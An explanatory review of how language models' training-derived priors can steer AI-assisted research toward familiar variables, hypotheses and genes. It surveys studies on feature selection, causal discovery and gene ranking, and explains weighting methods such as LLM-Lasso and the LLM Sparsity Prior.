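# Do language-model priors steer AI-assisted discovery toward conventional wisdom?

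## How a language model's expectations can shape a search

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Researchers now use such models to help decide which columns of a dataset to study, what might explain a pattern, which experiment to run and which result to follow up. Some also use auditing agents, which are language models with tools that look for hidden behavior in other AI models. All of these jobs involve choosing among more possibilities than anyone can test, and the choice depends partly on the expectations the model acquired in training.

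A language model's expectations may work against unusual discoveries. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that a model absorbs a field's consensus from published papers and becomes biased against ideas far from it. Journals have already narrowed that record by favoring positive results and ideas that fit the prevailing theory. Bisht and colleagues give the example of quasicrystals. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers held to be impossible for a periodic crystal. Bisht and colleagues suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. That is a guess, and human scientists were also hostile to the finding for years. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

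### Where the expectations come from

In statistics, a prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking new evidence into account. A language model's prior is what training has led it to treat as likely before it is given the data at hand. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) explain how training does this in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. In ordinary text, the word "actor" occurs near "award" more often than near "battle". A program that learns to predict words will therefore give a higher probability to "The actor won the award" than to "The actor won the battle", even without being taught anything about actors.

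Semantic plausibility is how likely a relationship seems from the meaning of the words describing it, without data. Kauf and colleagues measured how well three small open models capture it. On pairs like the one about the actor, the models gave the plausible sentence the higher probability 91 to 93% of the time. On harder pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they did so 71 to 82% of the time. Text is a skewed record of the world, because people write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows.

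The same mechanism applies to a table of numbers. In a dataset about crop yields, a column named "rainfall" looks relevant before anyone has read the values, and one named "clerk's initials" does not.

Saying that a model has a prior describes its behavior and does not imply that the model performs a probability calculation internally, as Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) point out in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave small models random strings of letters and asked how many places along the alphabet someone had shifted the original message. The strings contained no message, so all 26 answers were equally good, but each model favored some answers over others, in its own pattern.

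### The stages of a search

A candidate is a variable, hypothesis, test or explanation that a search could choose for further study. An AI-assisted search chooses among candidates when it selects variables, proposes hypotheses, picks tests, interprets results and ranks what to pursue. The order of these steps varies, and many systems repeat them several times.

In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) built ExperiGen, a system of this kind with two language-model agents. They used it to study, among other questions, what makes a counterargument persuasive in an online debate. The first agent reads a summary of the dataset and proposes a hypothesis, for instance that citations help. The second decides how to measure citations, which other factors to hold constant and which statistical test to apply, then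 runs the analysis and reports the size of the effect. The first agent uses the report to revise its hypothesis. Hypotheses that pass a strict threshold enter a bank, which shapes the next round of proposals.

Sengupta and colleagues treat each new proposal as a draw from the model's prior, a distribution that reflects which relationships its training makes plausible. The prior can also act at other stages. The model may skip a column, choose a test that could not have shown the effect, attribute a strange result to measurement error, or rank a true finding last. Later stages cannot easily repair an early omission. Bisht and colleagues note that when a second agent criticizes or re-ranks hypotheses, it only reorders those the model has already produced.

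### Filters and weights

A search can use a prior in two ways. A filter removes candidates, so that later data cannot bring them back. A weight favors some candidates but lets data overrule it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

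The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis odds of 1 to 999, or one chance in a thousand, and an experiment then yields evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 10,000 to 999, a probability of about 91%.

Now suppose that the search had dropped every hypothesis with less than a 1% chance of being true before the experiment. The model would still have assigned the hypothesis a small probability, but the cutoff would have treated it as impossible, because it would never be compared with the evidence. Some statistical methods instead use the model's estimates as weights, which raise or lower the amount of evidence needed to select a variable without excluding it in advance.

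A single study rarely provides evidence of 10,000 to 1. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, puts the likelihood ratio of a typical statistically significant study at 16. If the prior odds of a hypothesis are 1 to 999, one such study raises them to about 1 to 62, and it takes three independent ones to make the hypothesis more likely true than false. A low prior therefore acts as a weight, which evidence can overcome, only if there is money for enough studies. If a team tests candidates in order of plausibility and the money runs out after fifty, the ordering has in effect filtered out the fifty-first.

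A language model's expectations can outweigh the data when examples are few. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict numbers from known formulas, such as how far a beam bends given its depth and width. They supplied examples in which the two inputs had swapped roles, so that the numbers contradicted the variable names. With five examples, the names accounted for between 4% of the prediction (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 81% (Gemini 3 Flash). On one task, the shear strength of soil, the predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. With twenty examples, the names lost their influence as contradictions accumulated, and four of the five models shifted roughly in line with Bayes' rule. Ma and colleagues point out that new observations in science are often few and often depart from established knowledge.

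A language model can misjudge a surprising result by giving it too much weight as well as by holding too firmly to its priors. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis and asked for a probability after each one. This let them separate a model's starting belief from the weight it gave each result. The models tended to revise their probabilities more than the results justified.

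### What a shortlist can lose

In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 variables, 20 of which affect the outcome. The connection sounds plausible for 15 of the 20 and implausible for the other 5. A language model reads the variable names and picks a shortlist of 100. The shortlist contains 14 of the 15 plausible variables and none of the 5 implausible ones.

Recall is the share of the available true findings that a search recovers. Here it is 14 out of 20, or 70%, overall and zero for the surprising variables.

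The model has done well by most standards. A random shortlist of 100 would contain about two of the 20 variables that matter, so a team that looked only at overall recall would have little reason to look further. Yet the random shortlist would have had about a 41% chance of containing at least one of the five surprising variables. Reserving a few places for random picks would help little. If the team kept the model's best 80 and drew the other 20 at random from everything else, each surprising variable would have only about a 2% chance of being included.

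Losses also multiply across the stages of a search. If a surprising candidate has a 50% chance of surviving each of four stages, about 6% of such candidates survive all four (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). With a 90% chance at each stage, about 66% do. The disadvantage is less than two to one at a single stage but more than ten to one over the whole search, and an experiment on one stage alone would show only the smaller figure. This calculation assumes that the chance of survival stays the same among candidates that have survived so far. If one model runs every stage, the surprising candidates it proposes may also pass its ranking easily, and the later losses would then be smaller.

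### The case for using a prior

Surprising hypotheses are usually false, and testing them costs money. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) imagines a study of 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten have a real link to schizophrenia. The study has a 60% chance of detecting each real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of the other variants, so it would find about six real links and some 5,000 false ones. If prior knowledge could cut the list to 1,000 variants and keep eight of the ten real ones, the same study would find about five real links and fifty false ones. The cut would lose two real variants, but a laboratory could afford to check the links the study found.

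Language models have knowledge of this kind. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell the abstracts of recent papers from copies with a changed result. Each model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better. Models chose correctly 81.4% of the time, and human experts 63.4%. Ma and colleagues found that the benefit was greatest when data were scarcest. With only five examples, all five models predicted better than standard statistical learning programs, but the advantage had almost disappeared by 100 examples.

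Laboratory experiments are harder to predict. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on twelve recent models rank experimental conditions by outcome without seeing the measurements. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0, the best configuration scored 0.478 on the public tasks. The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Luo and colleagues similarly found that the same items tended to be difficult for different models, but that these difficulties had little in common with those of the human experts. Checking one language model with another is therefore less reliable than it may appear.

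*Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) describes a trade-off in using an AI agent to look for patterns in large collections of text. Training steers the agent toward productive hypotheses, but makes it less likely to find patterns that no earlier study anticipates.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The view that language models pull research toward conventional wisdom combines four claims: (1) models concentrate their proposals on a narrow range of ideas, (2) their priors cause this concentration, (3) the search misses surprising ideas that are true, and (4) it misses more of them than people do when they search without the model. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all four.

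Concentration is the easiest to show because it requires only a collection of proposals and a measure of their similarity. Bisht and colleagues gave hypothesis-writing tasks in two natural sciences to twelve leading models from four providers, and the models' answers converged in meaning. This could be a fault, or the models could have found the best available ideas.

It takes an experiment to show that a model's prior causes its proposals to cluster, because clustering can have other causes. In human genetics, 5% of the protein-coding genes account for half of the publications, according to *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*. Habit could explain this, but *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that neglected genes also tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues, which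 makes them harder to study by standard methods. A model's proposals might cluster for similar reasons, such as which data are available.

Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, came closer to isolating the cause. They asked models, with and without labelled examples, for rules that would separate two classes of item, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews. With the simplest method, GPT-4o's best rules were right 68.56% of the time with examples and 68.62% without. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels, accuracy mostly changed by less than three percentage points. The rules evidently came mostly from the model's prior rather than the data. However, the model had a good deal of training relevant to these tasks, and its rules worked about as well without examples as with them.

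To show that a search misses surprising truths, researchers need to know whether any of the hypotheses it passed over were true. Passing over false hypotheses loses no discoveries, even if the search favors conventional ideas. Researchers can know which hypotheses were true if they planted the true findings themselves or if they also tested the rejected candidates.

The human baseline for judging a language model is not high. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) examined 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. The studies found changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named 161, which scientists had already studied much more than the rest. An abstract has room for only a few names, so the small number matters less than which genes the researchers picked. Their experiments had found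 the neglected genes, but they passed over them when they wrote up the results. A fair test of a language model would give the same data and budget to people working with and without it, then count the surprising findings from each group that prove true.

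## Choosing variables by their names

Variable selection, or feature selection, means choosing which columns of a dataset to keep. Statistical programs keep the columns whose values help predict the outcome. A language model can choose columns from their headings alone.

### What the prompt contains

The simplest prompt names an outcome and a variable and asks how useful the variable would be for predicting the outcome. The model might, for instance, give blood pressure a score between 0 and 1 for predicting heart failure. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, tested three procedures of this kind:

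1. Scoring: the model sees one variable at a time and gives it a score, and the researchers keep the variables with the highest scores. Two columns that measure nearly the same thing may both score high, because the model never compares them.
2. Ranking: the model sees all the names at once and puts them in order of importance.
3. Step-by-step choice: the model adds one variable at a time to an empty list. After each addition, a program learns to predict the outcome from the variables chosen so far, and the next prompt reports how accurate it was.

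The model gets information from the data only when it chooses variables step by step, and even then it sees only a single accuracy figure for the variables it has already picked. It can tell from this figure that a choice was poor, but not that a variable it rejected would have been better.

On 14 datasets with about 10 to 70 variables each, the variables GPT-4 chose predicted outcomes about as well as those chosen by established statistical methods such as the LASSO, which shrinks the influence of unhelpful variables to zero. The three procedures did about equally well. Four of the datasets came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 also did well on seven larger datasets of about 3,000 variables each, from a US population survey and from hospital intensive care. Smaller models were less reliable. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters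 (numbers adjusted during training), chose little better than chance on a basketball dataset.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that researchers could also ask a model which variables to collect. This could save money where each variable means another medical test or survey question, but it would turn the model's prior into a strict filter, because nobody would have data on the variables it left out. LLM-Lasso and its successors instead use the model's scores as weights. Jeong and colleagues also warn that choosing by name may fail when the relationships in the data do not match what the names suggest, as is the case for any surprising variable.

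Some prompts include more than names. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, gave models the average, spread, range and share of missing values for each numerical column, and the most common entries for each column of categories. The prompts contained no individual rows, so they didn't show how any column related to the outcome. Suppose two columns in a table of house sales have similar summaries, but one rises with the price and the other is random. Only their names could lead the model to the right one. An agent that can run code, like those in ExperiGen, can calculate the relationship itself, but it may do so only for columns that already look promising.

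### Real, neutral and wrong names

A name-removal test measures how much a model relies on meaningful names by replacing them with neutral or shuffled ones. Memar and colleagues ran one on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model chose variables under three conditions: with the original names, with neutral labels, and with names shuffled so that every column carried another column's name. Each condition kept the summary statistics with their true columns and hid the names of the dataset and the outcome.

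Changing the names of variables can change how many a model picks, and longer lists often predict better, so Memar and colleagues made the model pick the same number in each condition. They then trained a standard prediction program on the chosen variables and measured its accuracy on unseen cases. They did this for six datasets, three with numerical outcomes (regression) and three with categorical outcomes (classification).

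| Type of task | Measure | Gain from real names over neutral labels | Gain from real names over shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | R-squared | 0.196 | 0.161 |
| Classification | ROC-AUC | 0.016 | 0.008 |

R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. A perfect program scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. ROC-AUC is the chance that a program scores a random case in a category higher than a random case outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1. On these scales, the names made a large difference in regression and a very small one in classification.

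Most of the regression gain came from one dataset. Compared with neutral labels, real names raised R-squared by 0.416 on Parkinson's disease data, 0.141 on student performance and 0.032 on house prices. On house prices, shuffled names did much more harm than neutral labels. R-squared was 0.886 with real names, about 0.85 with neutral labels and 0.542 with shuffled names. The model picked many of the same names after shuffling as it had with the real names, but they now belonged to other columns, and the two selections had no column in common.

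However, shuffled names did slightly better than neutral labels on average across the three regression datasets, which is odd if wrong names mislead the model. With so few datasets, this could be chance. The test may also understate the effect of names in ordinary use, because the model was not told what outcome it was choosing variables to predict.

Real names helped the model, but programs that examined the data generally did better. In the main comparison, where the model could see the names of the dataset and outcome, its choices led to an average R-squared of 0.571 and an average ROC-AUC of 0.819. mRMR, a statistical method that looks for informative variables that overlap little, averaged 0.692 and 0.889. It had an advantage because it kept about half of the variables, while the model kept 30%. When Memar and colleagues limited the statistical methods to about a third of the variables,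 those methods still did better on five of the six datasets than a version of the small model with extra training for the task. The exception was the Parkinson's data, where real names had helped most.

These results are less favorable to language models than those of Jeong and colleagues, perhaps partly because of model size. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times the size of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 0.682 and 0.878, close to mRMR, although it kept 61% of the variables. The name-removal test used only the Qwen model, and today's leading models are far more capable.

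The test also measured only prediction, not how many surprising variables the model dropped. Counting those would require columns that affect the outcome but have names that suggest no connection with it.

### Names in causal discovery

Causal discovery goes further than variable selection: it aims to draw a network with arrows from causes to effects. Data can often show that two variables are connected without showing which one influences the other, so researchers have used language models to infer the direction.

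Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, built a method called MosaCD. It first uses statistical tests to remove links that the data do not support. A language model then receives the names and descriptions of each remaining pair of linked variables, along with the relevant test results, and chooses a direction for the link. MosaCD repeats each question with the possible answers in both orders, keeps only consistent replies and discards any that contradict the tests. It then applies a set of rules to infer further directions from those it has kept.

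Lyu and colleagues replaced the variables' names with those of animals, colors or atoms to see how much the names contributed. They did the same for other methods, including Causal Disco, which treats the language model as an expert who makes mistakes. They also asked a model to draw the whole network directly from the list of variables. The three networks below concern lung disease (Asia, 8 variables), car insurance (Insurance, 27) and liver disease (Hepar2, 70). The scores are F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect network.

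| Method | Asia | Insurance | Hepar2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MosaCD, real names → aliases | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.36 |
| Causal Disco, real names → aliases | 0.86 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.22 | 0.92 → 0.25 |
| Whole network from the model, real names → aliases | 0.71 → 0.22 | 0.27 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| Best of three purely statistical methods | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Without useful variable names, MosaCD did about as well as the statistical methods. Causal Disco had the best score on Hepar2 with real names, but without them it did worse than the statistical methods on all three networks. How much a method's performance drops without useful names therefore depends on how well it can use the data alone.

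Replacing a variable's name with an animal's name removes information without suggesting a wrong answer. Tests that do this, like tests of programs that look for equations among anonymous quantities, show what happens when a model has little useful prior knowledge, but not what happens when it has a strong expectation that is wrong.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CausalBN-Bench*, did the opposite and made names clearer, for example by changing "Asia" to "Visiting to Asia". Most of the 19 models they tested became more accurate, but there was almost no gain on two networks that contain variables named with codes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models understood causes through the meaning of words rather than through numbers. Their results suggest a milder conclusion, since GPT models improved on small and medium-sized networks when the prompt included 500 rows of data. The other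 models could not process that much data, a limitation of models at the time.

### Networks that models recognize

When accuracy falls after renaming, it may be because the model can no longer use general knowledge, such as that smoking causes lung disease, or because it can no longer recall a published diagram from the variable names. Asia, Insurance and Hepar2 are standard test cases, so their diagrams may well be in the training data.

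Memory cannot explain all of the benefit. Lyu and colleagues also tested MosaCD on three networks published after the language model's training data ended. It scored 0.65, 0.73 and 0.39, while the best of the same statistical methods scored 0.32, 0.53 and 0.28.

Disguising the names does not rule out memory either. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) renamed the variables in 26 networks while keeping their meaning, so that "asia" became "endemic_travel". They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate from 0 to 10 how easily someone could identify each disguised network. Alarm, a network about monitoring hospital patients, received a 9 because its 37 variables, including groups about heart rate and ventilation, were enough to identify it. For well-known networks, Claude also matched the disguised names to the originals. Many lesser-known networks scored only 2 or 3.

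These ratings come from one model, and the main experiment used smaller models that may not have recognized as much. The language models also helped only slightly more on recognizable networks than on others, with a correlation between 0.14 and 0.18. Still, ruling out memory would require new networks or meaningless variable names.

Kitson and Constantinou also found that statistical programs with 10,000 rows of data recovered 80% of the true links, while language models working from names and descriptions recovered 60%. The programs found 445 links that the models missed, and the models found 103 that the programs missed. But the models got the direction right for 96% of the links they found, compared with 77% for the programs.

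The prompt itself probably lowered the models' recall. To keep answers short, it told them to list only links they considered at least 50% likely to exist, which is a severe filter. This did limited damage because Kitson and Constantinou averaged the models' answers with the statistical results instead of letting the models remove links. The combined networks kept 379 of the 445 links that only the statistical programs had found.

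The comparison favored the programs because the data were clean simulations generated from the networks. The networks came from experts or literature reviews, so the missing links were not necessarily surprising. Language models can evidently miss many relationships that specialists already accept.

### Well-studied and little-studied genes

Genes are a practical test of these preferences because scientists have studied some genes far more than others. A model's preference for certain genes matters both in analyzing existing data and in gene-perturbation experiments, where researchers alter genes and observe the effects.

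Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, tested 27 models on questions about human genes. They compared genes with established names to genes whose names begin with "LOC", a provisional label for predicted genes that usually have few publications. The models were much more accurate on the established genes in all three tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contain more text about these genes and because their names often hold clues to the answer, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects. LOC genes are also an extreme group, so the gap may be smaller for a neglected gene with an ordinary name. Models with special biomedical training had no consistent advantage.

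Some questions, such as which proteins are related to a gene, had several correct answers. On these questions, precision (the share of a model's answers that were correct) was almost always higher than recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gave). A shortlist from such a model can look convincing because most of its entries are correct and readers can't see what is missing.

*Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (Neeley, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models rank candidate genes in 1,353 solved cases of genetic disease. For each patient, a model received the symptoms and up to 50 candidate genes, one of which was the known cause. GPT-4, the best of the models, ranked the right gene first about 30% of the time.

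Genes with more submissions to ClinVar, a public database where laboratories report genetic variants and their links to disease, tended to rank higher. Neeley and colleagues treat this as a bias toward well-studied genes, but some of it may be justified. Laboratories are likely to report more variants in genes that often cause disease, so a large number of submissions is also a reason to suspect a gene. Genes also tended to rank lower if they came later in the prompt, which has no such justification because the researchers had shuffled the list.

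To reduce both effects, Neeley and colleagues divided the candidates into random groups of five, asked GPT-3.5 for probabilities within each group, and averaged the results over repeated draws. The model then found more of the right genes. Random grouping should cancel the effect of list order, but it is less clear how it would cancel the effect of fame, since changing a gene's group doesn't change how well known it is.

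The study also gives a rough idea of how GPT-4 did when the answer was less obvious. For 270 patients, the researchers had GPT-4 write a short assessment of the candidate genes and then judge whether any had a direct link to the symptoms. Its ranking put the true cause first in more than 30% of cases where it found a link, but in only 20% of cases where it found none. Both GPT models are now old and newer ones would probably do better, but the difference between the two groups may remain.

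### Why prediction can improve when true variables disappear

In a breast-cancer study, a language model kept only 6 of 16 validated genes, a recall of 38%, yet prediction improved.

Genes often rise and fall together, so one can stand in for another. In an invented example, the outcome depends on a single process in the cell. Each of 16 genes reflects that process plus random noise, which is independent for each gene and varies as much as the process does. Someone who predicts the outcome from the average of *k* of these genes gets:

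R-squared = *k* / (*k* + 1)

The predictive power is 16/17, or 0.94, with all 16 genes and 6/7, or 0.86, with six. The selection drops more than 60% of the genes but loses only about 9% of the predictive power.

A language model that discards ten relevant genes can still improve prediction if it also discards thousands of irrelevant ones. When a dataset has thousands of genes and few patients, some irrelevant genes will match the outcome by luck, and a program that learns from these coincidences will make worse predictions for new patients.

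Average accuracy also gives little weight to effects that occur in few people. If a gene determines the outcome for 1% of patients and has no effect on the rest, ignoring it can spoil the predictions for only that 1%, even though the gene might have revealed a separate form of the disease.

The experiments above suggest that a selection can drop many variables without noticeably reducing accuracy. In their datasets with about 3,000 variables, Jeong and colleagues found that prediction hardly improved once a method had kept 30% of the variables, whichever method they tried. An accuracy score would therefore be little help in identifying useful variables among the other 70%. In Memar and colleagues' main comparison of ten approaches, keeping every variable had the best average rank, so accuracy gave no reason to drop any.

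A short list of genes may be enough for a hospital to predict well which patients will relapse, but a researcher who wants to know which genes are involved in the disease also needs the ten that the model left out.

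## Letting the data overrule the model's choice of variables

Three statistical methods, LLM-Lasso, the LLM Sparsity Prior and Statsformer, use a language model's scores as weights instead of as a filter. Each uses the data to set how much influence the scores have.

### LLM-Lasso

The Lasso predicts an outcome by multiplying each variable by a number, its coefficient, and adding up the results. It looks for the coefficients that make this quantity as small as possible:

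½ × (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

Here β₁ to βₚ are the coefficients of the *p* variables. The second part penalizes large coefficients. This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those variables, and a larger λ removes more. Researchers usually try a range of values for λ and keep the one that predicts best on data they held back, as *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025) describes.

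The ordinary Lasso applies the same penalty rate to every variable. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, gave each variable its own. A language model reads the variables' names and a description of the task, and scores each variable's importance. If a variable has score *w*, its part of the penalty becomes:

λ × w^(−η) × |β|

The setting η (eta) controls how much the scores matter. At η = 0, every variable has the same penalty, as in the ordinary Lasso. At η = 2, a variable with a score of 1 has 25 times the penalty of one with a score of 5. If the variables are uncorrelated, the low-scoring one then needs a link to the outcome 25 times as strong to be selected. At η = 10, the link must be almost ten million times as strong, so the weighting can in effect filter out low-scoring variables.

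LLM-Lasso chooses η by cross-validation. The program divides the data into several parts, fits the coefficients on all but one part, and measures the error on the part it left out. It repeats this for each part, then picks the η with the lowest total error.

Zhang and colleagues say that LLM-Lasso is therefore guaranteed never to do worse than the ordinary Lasso. This is true only of the error measured in cross-validation, where η = 0 (the ordinary Lasso) is one of the options. Another value of η may have the lowest error there by chance and then predict worse than the ordinary Lasso on new patients.

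The team also tested LLM-Lasso on measurements of 1,592 genes in 161 lymphoma samples, after replacing 800 of the gene names with random strings. They chose the genes that seemed most relevant according to a medical database. GPT-4o made up facts about the strings, but the weight protected LLM-Lasso from the bad scores, and it still told two types of lymphoma apart about as accurately as the ordinary Lasso. A method that filtered genes by score alone lacked this protection and did noticeably worse than random selection.

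Good scores can still put unfamiliar genes at a disadvantage. The most successful prompt told the model to rely "only on established evidence or strong biological rationale" and to expect few genes to matter. These instructions are sensible for prediction, but they lead the model to give a poor score to any gene whose role nobody has described.

Correlated variables make this worse. When several variables rise and fall together, the Lasso tends to keep one of them more or less at random, as *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) points out. The scores make it favor the familiar one instead. Suppose an obscure gene causes a disease and a famous gene is only correlated with it. LLM-Lasso will tend to keep the famous gene, and cross-validation will not reveal the mistake, because both genes predict the disease about equally well.

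### The LLM Sparsity Prior

Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, put the scores into a "spike-and-slab" model. This kind of model starts with a probability that each variable belongs in the prediction formula. If a variable doesn't belong, its coefficient is zero. The data then raise or lower the probability. Analysts normally give all variables the same starting probability, but the LLM Sparsity Prior sets it by this formula:

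starting probability = s × w^η / (average of w^η over all variables)

The score *w* is a whole number, from 1 to 5 in the main experiments, and *s* is the average starting probability. For four variables with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and *s* = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Setting | Score 5 | Score 3 | Score 1 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| η = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
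| η = 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the scores change which variables the model expects to matter but not how many.

Under Bayes' rule, a low score means a variable needs stronger evidence. At η = 0, each variable starts with odds of 1 to 3, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes it as likely as not to belong. At η = 2, a variable with a score of 1 starts with odds of 1 to 35 and needs a likelihood ratio of 35. By Pauker's estimate, a typical significant study has a likelihood ratio of 16, which would be more than enough at η = 0 but too little at η = 2.

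The method treats η as unknown. It starts with a 50% chance that η is exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly over ten positive values. If the data support variables other than those with high scores, η = 0 becomes more likely and the scores lose influence. The spike-and-slab version averages over the possible values of η, whereas LLM-Lasso uses only one.

### Testing the methods with good and bad scores

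Skinner and colleagues proposed two measures of how good a set of scores is. Both compare the scores with the truth, so they are easiest to use in simulations:

- **Average agreement:** rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and count the truth as 1 for a variable that matters and 0 for one that does not. The measure is 1 minus the average gap between the two.
- **Pairwise agreement:** for every ordered pair of variables, check whether the scores place the first above the second exactly when the truth does. The measure is the share of pairs that match.

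Either measure can be high even when a model misses almost all the variables that matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 variables matter, and a model gives the top score to one of those 20 and the bottom score to the other 999. It has missed 19 of the 20 but still gets 0.98 on both measures, because it is right about the 980 irrelevant variables.

Because the truth is unknown in real data, Skinner and colleagues suggest using a statistical estimate instead, but they warn that this estimate is likely to be poor when data are scarce.

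They tested the methods on simulated datasets with 1,000 variables, 20 of which affected the outcome, and either 100 or 250 observations. The quality of the scores, measured by average agreement, ranged from 0.5 (random) to 1 (perfect). They compared each method with its baseline, the same method without scores, and measured how far the estimated coefficients were from the true ones.

Good scores helped all the methods. When score quality was 0.9, the LLM Sparsity Prior cut the spike-and-slab model's error by about three quarters. With scores of 0.7 or lower, LLM-Lasso's error was up to 1.64 times that of the ordinary Lasso. The LLM Sparsity Prior stayed close to its baseline even when the scores were random. Skinner and colleagues suspect that middling scores cause cross-validation to give them too much weight.

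In the simulation, a true variable with the lowest score represents a surprising finding. The table shows how often each method included true variables at a quality of 0.7 with 100 observations. For the spike-and-slab methods, the figures are average inclusion probabilities. The spike-and-slab Lasso is a variant with Lasso-like penalties.

| Method | Without scores | With scores: true variables scored 1 | Scored 3 | Scored 5 |
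|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, with scores as LLM-Lasso | 89.7% | 0% | 59.8% | 98.4% |
| Spike-and-slab, with the LLM Sparsity Prior | 27.2% | 20.2% | 31.9% | 41.2% |
| Spike-and-slab Lasso, with the LLM Sparsity Prior | 48.3% | 56.7% | 69.0% | 75.0% |

LLM-Lasso dropped every true variable that had the lowest score, while the ordinary Lasso kept about 90% of them. The LLM Sparsity Prior lowered the chance of finding these variables in the spike-and-slab model but raised it in the spike-and-slab Lasso. The improvement may have occurred because the scores helped the program identify the other true variables, which left less unexplained variation to hide the low-scoring ones.

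The ordinary Lasso had high recall, but it also kept 7% of the irrelevant variables, or nearly 70 of them. The simulation may be easier than real life, because its scoring errors fell on variables at random, while a real model's errors probably fall mostly on obscure ones.

### Predicting kidney injury

Skinner and colleagues then applied their method to unpublished hospital records of heart surgery patients to predict the rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, 60 hours after the operation. They analyzed five groups, including patients over 80 and women who smoked, each with 163 to 265 patients and more than 1,000 variables. GPT-5.2 scored the variables without seeing the data.

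The scores reduced the spike-and-slab model's prediction error in all five groups, by 5% on average, though in two groups the improvement was well within the margin of error. They also improved the spike-and-slab Lasso in four of the five. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5.2 for the probabilities and used them directly, the spike-and-slab model did worse in every group, with its error rising by about a third among women who smoked.

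The scores also changed which variables the model selected. They raised the probability of including red blood cell transfusion during surgery from 2.5% to 60.2%. Doctors already knew that transfusions were associated with kidney injury, so the method recovered an expected variable that the data alone had been too weak to identify.

The prompt would have made some unexpected variables hard to find. Any measurement from the first 12 hours after surgery could score no higher than 3, because abnormal readings are common then and usually pass. The prompt also required a score of 1 or 2 for variables that recorded how often staff had ordered a test, unless there was strong reason to think the orders reflected a doctor's concern about the kidneys. The researchers wrote these rules, so the scores depended on their expectations as well as the model's priors.

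### Statsformer

In *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), members of the LLM-Lasso team extended the approach to several kinds of prediction program. Their system, Statsformer, uses the Lasso, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes. Each program uses the scores differently. For example, the scores alter the penalties in the Lasso, and in the tree methods they raise the chance that the program considers a variable when it splits the data.

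Statsformer trains several versions of each program with different degrees of trust in the scores, always including one that ignores them. It then combines the versions by out-of-fold stacking:

1. Divide the data into *K* parts, called folds.
2. Train every version on all the folds but one, and record its predictions for the fold left out. Repeat until each fold has been left out once.
3. Find the blend of versions whose recorded predictions have the smallest error. Each version's share must be zero or more, and the shares must add up to 1.
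4. Retrain the versions on all the data and combine their predictions in those shares.

Versions that rely on misleading scores should predict the held-out data badly and receive little or no share. The paper proves a guarantee about this. Under certain assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ:

error of the blend ≤ error of the best possible blend + C × √(K × ln(LK/δ) / n)

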